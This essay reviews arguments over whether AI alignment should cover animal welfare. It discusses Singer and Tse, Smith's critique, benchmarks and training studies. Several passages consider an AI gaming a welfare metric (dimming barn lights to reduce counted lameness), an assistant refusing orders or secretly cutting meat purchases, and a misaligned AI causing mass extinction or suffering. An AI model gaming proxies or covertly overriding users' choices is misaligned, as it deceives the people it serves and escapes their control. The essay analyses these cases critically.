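Wesley J. Smith, who chairs the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, attacked the *Nautilus* article in a *National Review* piece, republished by Humanize as *Peter Singer Decries AI "Speciesism"*. He argued that AI systems are right to describe animals' legal status as it is, and that making them repeat Singer's ideology would leave them untrustworthy and biased against humans. He added that veganism isn't compulsory and that people who want an AI that rejects speciesism should build their own. He directed his criticism at Singer and didn't mention Tse.

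Smith misread part of the article when he said Singer was upset that GPT-5.1 had left animals out of its top three. Singer and Tse had presented the result as good news. But Smith has a point about the law. One of Singer and Tse's examples of bias was a legal AI tool that assumes animals are property. Someone asking such a tool about a stolen cow needs to know what the law says, and they don't explain how an unbiased tool would answer.

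The truthfulness score in the 2024 evaluation measures how well an answer matches the way people treat the animal, so an answer saying that people should treat shrimps better could lose points without containing a false statement. ChatGPT's answers about shrimps averaged 90 for truthfulness and 3 for consideration when it answered as if animals mattered only for their usefulness, and 50 and 96 when it answered as a Kantian. These results might also seem to support Smith, but the lower truthfulness score doesn't necessarily show that the kinder answers were less accurate.

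Distinguishing the world as it is from the world as it should be answers part of Smith's objection. When a user asks what the law says or how most hens live, the AI should describe the world as it is. Accuracy would sometimes help animals, as with the image classifiers that struggled to recognise hens in factory farms. But Delphi's answer that killing a pig is okay was a moral judgment, and an AI that repeats the majority's judgment is still taking a side. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, which introduced the revised benchmark, similarly criticised the earlier scoring for treating legal but harmful practices as neutral, which meant models could do well by deferring to the law.

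Smith could reply that an AI should report the range of opinion and let the user judge. That would be a reasonable rule for moral questions, but it helps less when a user asks for dinner ideas, because the AI has to suggest something.

Singer and Tse don't want AI to force anyone to go vegan. They say a household robot shouldn't always buy vegan food for a family that eats meat, because this would interfere with the family's sense of autonomy. They also argue, as they did for self-driving cars, that customers would go elsewhere, a reason that wouldn't apply if customers had no alternative. Still, they think it would be wrong for the robot to accept whatever the family wants without question, and they want AI systems to "tilt the balance to some degree".

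They don't say what tilting the balance would involve. A robot could suggest a bean stew alongside the steak and leave the choice to the family, or it could take away some of that choice by ordering less meat. Smith would probably object to both, but the second is much harder to defend, particularly if the family doesn't know.

Smith could accept all of these results and still deny that they show bias, by arguing that the models are right to treat pigs as food. But his belief that humans are special doesn't explain why a model should protect dogs and not pigs. He would need to defend that difference on other grounds, such as custom or people's attachment to their pets. Tse and his co-authors also haven't tested whether a chatbot's attitude to animals changes what its users buy or eat. Singer and Tse think the effect could be huge, but all three pieces measured only what AI systems produced.

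## Why does Tse think AI alignment should include animals?

The LessWrong reader who asked Tse how the 2022 paper was relevant to alignment thought that a section on whether AI systems can make ethical decisions came closest, but that even this didn't address the field's core concerns. The reader also thought that misaligned AI's biggest effect on animals would be to kill them all, which the paper didn't mention.

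Tse agreed that the paper didn't discuss alignment directly. He and Singer had avoided the subject, along with anything that sounded futuristic, to stay close to the usual conversation in AI ethics and to suit the taste of their Princeton funders. But he thought the paper's two premises might also support aligning AI with all sentient beings. In his view, an AI that aligns only with humans is "not really aligned".

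The reader found this uncontroversial and expected most people working on alignment to want a future that respects the interests of every being that matters morally. If so, Tse disagrees with the field mostly about what its methods do in practice.

### Would extinction be bad for animals?

In a 2022 forum comment, Tse wrote that most animals' lives contain more bad than good, so extinction could be good "for them". He didn't argue there for the claim about animals' lives. He thought an AI that made all nonhuman animals extinct could plausibly count as aligned, though possibly not. He also said that he and Singer probably couldn't and shouldn't say such things in a paper introducing a new field.

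The usual argument for that premise is that many species produce hundreds or thousands of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten. Whether their lives contain more suffering than pleasure depends on which of them are sentient and how much they feel, and nobody knows either precisely. In another comment, Fai suggested that researchers study whether wild animals' lives are good or bad on balance, and under what conditions. He wanted an answer partly because people who make other planets habitable might bring wild animals into existence there.

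The LessWrong reader replied that extinction might be better for animals than the present, because of factory farming, but would be worse for them than a future in which an aligned AI looked after their interests. This is a good reply, because an AI powerful enough to end all animal life could probably also make much of it better. Animals' bad lives today therefore don't show that an aligned AI would choose extinction.

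Tse also argued that, whether or not extinction would be good for animals, a misaligned AI might create far more suffering than extinction would end. The reader accepted this in principle but thought such outcomes unlikely. Another commenter suggested this could happen if an AI concluded that the way animals live now is good and multiplied it.

### The problem of measuring welfare

Tse had described a more immediate alignment problem in his first Effective Altruism Forum post. Some AI companies say their systems can improve farmed animals' welfare. Tse asked how anyone could make sure that a system really given that goal would improve welfare itself and not just the indicators of welfare. As far as he knew, humans had always defined those indicators and labelled the data showing whether a farm met them.

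Lameness in chickens is a simple example. People watch videos of birds walking and label each bird as lame or healthy. An AI system learns to predict the labels, then adjusts the feed and lighting to reduce the number of birds it labels lame. That number might fall because the birds walk better, or because birds in dimmer light barely walk, which leaves little for the cameras to record. And if the people labelling the videos missed a kind of pain that doesn't affect how a bird walks, the system will miss it too, even if it lowers the number only by helping birds walk better.

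AI systems that serve people have the same problem, but people can complain if they feel terrible despite good measurements. Farmers can't rely on production as a check either because, as Singer and Tse point out in Nautilus, animals can keep growing, laying eggs or giving milk while they suffer from crowding and each other's aggression. One partial remedy would be to check the results with measures the system wasn't set up to improve, such as stress hormones.

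Singer and Tse also worry that problems on fully automated farms may go unnoticed. Farm workers occasionally see something they can't bear and report it to an animal welfare organisation, and these reports may stop if machines replace the workers. They also see a possible legal loophole. The UK's Animal Welfare Act makes it an offence for "a person" to neglect the needs of an animal in their care, and it might be unclear who that person is if AI and robots run everything. The loophole is probably narrower than they suggest, since the Act always treats an animal's owner as responsible for it.

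### Why factory farming could last

How much this matters depends partly on how long people keep farming animals. Tse thinks it could be a very long time. He points out that fish and insects are cheap to raise, and that early space advocates such as Gerard O'Neill included animal husbandry in their designs for space colonies. The Canadian Space Agency and a Beijing university have since shown interest in farming fish or insects in space. AI could make this more practical by running farms without people.

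He also doubted that cultivated meat would use less energy and fewer resources than every kind of farming. Growing tissue in a factory means organising molecules into complex structures, which living bodies already do quite efficiently. He did not expect compassion to end factory farming easily either, because past moral progress mostly extended concern to other humans, who have the same kind of nervous system as those in power and, unlike fish, can say what they are suffering.

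*Factory farming in a cosmic future*, a forum post by another author, reports Tse's estimate that if humans settle the whole Solar System, they could farm and kill as many as 10²⁷ vertebrates. Even at Tse's 0.1% chance of this happening, the expected number would be 10²⁴, equal to about five trillion years of farming at the current rate of roughly 200 billion vertebrates a year.

That calculation overstates Tse's case, because it combines 10²⁷, the top of his range, with the 0.1% chance that farming lasts at all. The chance of reaching the top must be smaller. Tse accepted in a comment that his upper estimates would be much lower if most future people were digital, since digital people would have little reason to keep animals. He also set his critics an impossible standard by saying they needed to prove that factory farming would certainly end. It would be more useful to know how much anyone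 can change the odds today, which can't be worked out from a large expected number.

*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, a post for people who expect AI to transform the world soon, predicts instead that animals won't play a very important role in the future by default. On this view, much of the possible suffering would come from people being tortured, and much of the possible good from people flourishing. The post's author and Tse disagree mainly about whether anyone will still want animals once there are other ways to make food, and neither has much evidence.

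Tse returned to the question more recently, when a forum poll asked what would have contributed most if factory farming ended before 2100. He leaned towards social and moral change. He thought there was almost no chance that cultivated meat would end factory farming on its own, because people like many different kinds of seafood, often want to eat animals fresh or whole, and will pay extra for "the real thing". But he also thought that if factory farming had ended, cultivated meat would have replaced more than 70% of it. That would make cultivated meat the biggest contributor by volume, so his answer makes sense only if "contributed the most" means ending the factory farming that cultivated meat hadn't replaced.

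He added that people also farm animals for fur, for research, as pets and as food for pets. He worries a lot about a new use, in which people fit animals with electronics to control them remotely. Cheap cultivated meat would not help most of these animals.

Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* retells a story that Tse has used to urge advocates to act early. In 1935, an American animal advocate hears that farmers are trying to keep chickens in indoor cages and decides it will never work. The birds lack vitamin D without sunlight, disease spreads quickly, and there is nowhere to put the waste. Then companies start selling synthetic vitamin D and antibiotics, and farmers find they can mostly ignore the pollution. The story shows how quickly practical obstacles can disappear, but the example was chosen in hindsight, after the technology had succeeded.

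### The case for basic alignment

Three years after the LessWrong exchange, Tse made the argument he had left out of the first paper. He wrote *AI Alignment* (2025) with Singer, Soenke Ziesche and Adrià Moret, a philosopher who also writes about the welfare of AI systems. They argue that we should prevent harm to animals when this doesn't require a significant sacrifice. AI systems aligned in ways that largely disregard animals pose serious risks to them, in both the near and long term. Tse and his co-authors expect that giving AI systems a basic level of concern for animal welfare would greatly reduce the harm, so they think there are strong moral reasons to do so.

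The premise is modest, which makes it hard to reject. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, discuss people who grant that animals have some moral value but think that duties to humans nearly always outweigh it. The philosopher Mary Midgley called this attitude "relative dismissal". It gives no reason to refuse protections that place almost no burden on humans, because almost no human interests are then at stake to outweigh those of the animals.

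The more doubtful step is that basic alignment would prevent much harm. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) summarise the near-term worry that chatbots may spread harmful attitudes to animals and false information about their needs. People may believe what they read because they increasingly learn from chatbots and form emotional bonds with them. This worry is plausible but untested. The long-term worry is that more capable systems will make decisions themselves, perhaps including how long factory farming lasts.

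### How developers could change a model

According to Kim and colleagues, the 2025 paper criticises three alignment methods for leaving animals out:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.
- In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of written principles.
- In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

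Each method has an obvious place to include animals. Developers could tell the people comparing answers to mark down needless cruelty, or add a principle or rule about it. *Why current language models should align*, by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, argues that leaving animals out is a moral choice and not a technical necessity.

Alignment training may even accidentally make models less likely to attribute minds to animals. Kim and colleagues studied three small models whose safety training had taught them to deny having minds. Asked to rate how far animals have minds on a scale from 0 to 10, the models averaged 4.04, while 500 Americans averaged 6.25. After the researchers removed the internal pattern that made the models refuse harmful requests, the score rose to 5.59. Kim and colleagues see this as some confirmation of the 2025 paper's concerns. However, they measured only what the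 models said about animals' minds, and they say more research is needed on how such models weigh animals' interests when making decisions.

There is also some evidence that a model can be trained to show more concern for animals without becoming less safe or capable. In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) gave a small Llama model extra training on artificial documents that showed concern for animals, and trained a second copy on documents about urban density. After both had learned to follow instructions, the first scored 55.7% on a test of concern for animals and the second 44.8%. The first model also showed more compassion for humans, and the researchers found no significant change in safety or ability.

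This supports the claim that concern for animals needn't have significant drawbacks, at least in a small model. The 11-point gain is harder to interpret. The benchmark has only 26 questions, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh present it as one of their contributions in the full version of *Alignment midtraining for animals*. People who create both the training material and the benchmark may unintentionally fit one to the other. The travel-booking study that Brazilek also worked on would be a tougher test, because its users never mention animals.

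Tse and his co-authors recommend policies to companies and governments, and describe the ones for companies as low-cost. Some rules have since moved closer to their recommendations. Anima International says it led a successful campaign in 2025 to include animal welfare in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although EU bodies still had to decide how to apply it. Anima International also compared the documents that set out how two companies' models should behave. Anthropic's mentions animals once, in an instruction that Claude consider their welfare. OpenAI's gives advocacy for animal welfare as an example of an "overly moralistic tone". A rule against preaching doesn't imply indifference to animals, but a model might learn from that example to avoid the subject.

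### Should AI answer only to human preferences?

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), thinks AI should be aligned with humans. Tse described him as wanting animals' interests to count only as much as humans care about them. According to Kim and colleagues, Russell suggested that successfully aligning AI with human values would by itself bring an appropriate degree of concern for animals.

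There is a good case for this view. Someone has to decide how much animals count, and if AI companies or philosophers do it, they impose a minority's ethics on everyone else. The danger grows with the AI's power. Animals vastly outnumber people, so a very capable system that gave animals' interests the same weight as similar human interests might constantly override people's wishes.

Part of Tse's answer is that aligning an AI with human preferences involves choosing which preferences it learns. In his first forum post, he suggested that alignment researchers would have more say in this than the average person, though he added that he was likely to be wrong. The choice matters because people's preferences conflict. Someone may buy the cheapest eggs every week but sincerely oppose keeping hens in cages. An AI that goes by the purchases will order eggs from caged hens, while one that goes by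 the stated view may not.

Russell could accept this and say that AI should follow people's considered preferences. Since most people oppose cruelty, that might lead to something close to basic alignment. But animals would still count only because humans care about them, and would stop counting if humans stopped caring. In a 2023 paper listed on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, Moret responded to proposals that a superintelligent AI should do what humans would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He argued that sentient non-humans should count directly too.

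### When is basic alignment not enough?

Coghlan and Parker, who had earlier catalogued AI's harms to animals, replied to the 2025 paper in 2026. They argued that basic alignment is sometimes not enough and that the right degree depends on the AI's purpose. Tse and his co-authors largely agreed. According to the abstract of their answer, they had emphasised "basic" alignment because of practical constraints, not because they thought alignment should stop there. They now say that adequate consideration of animals' interests requires going further as this becomes feasible and desirable.

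For example, a meal-planning assistant might choose recipes and order the food for a couple who ask for five cheap dinners and don't mention meat. Under basic alignment, the assistant would favour lentil curry over chicken curry if they would enjoy both equally, and it would answer truthfully if they asked how the chickens lived.

If the couple asks for roast chicken, what the assistant should do depends on what counts as a significant cost. Missing a favourite dinner is a small loss compared with a chicken's life in a crowded shed, so on a strict reading the assistant should suggest another dish and perhaps refuse to order the chicken. On a looser reading, annoying the couple is already a significant cost, so the assistant should order it. Singer and Tse think a household robot shouldn't force a family to go vegan, which suggests they would let the couple have the chicken, perhaps after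 the assistant offers an alternative.

Singer and Tse single out schools, companies and hospitals as places where an AI's attitude could affect far more animals. Suppose a school district uses the same assistant to plan 10,000 lunches a day. If one chicken makes six portions, replacing one of each pupil's chicken lunches with beans every week would mean buying about 1,700 fewer chickens a week. Basic alignment might still not require the change if the caterer considers the pupils' complaints a significant drawback. Coghlan and Parker's objection is persuasive here, because an assistant that plans meals for thousands of people should do more for animals than one that helps a couple with dinner.

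Tse and his co-authors can agree, since their gradual approach would let the district start with one bean lunch a week and add another if the pupils eat it. But "feasible and desirable" is vague. If a change is feasible only when customers accept it, the assistant will move no faster than public opinion, and in practice it may behave much like one built on Russell's view. If the pupils never came to like the beans, however, an assistant that went back to serving chicken could be perfectly aligned on Russell's view, while Tse and his co-authors would think it still had an obligation to the chickens.
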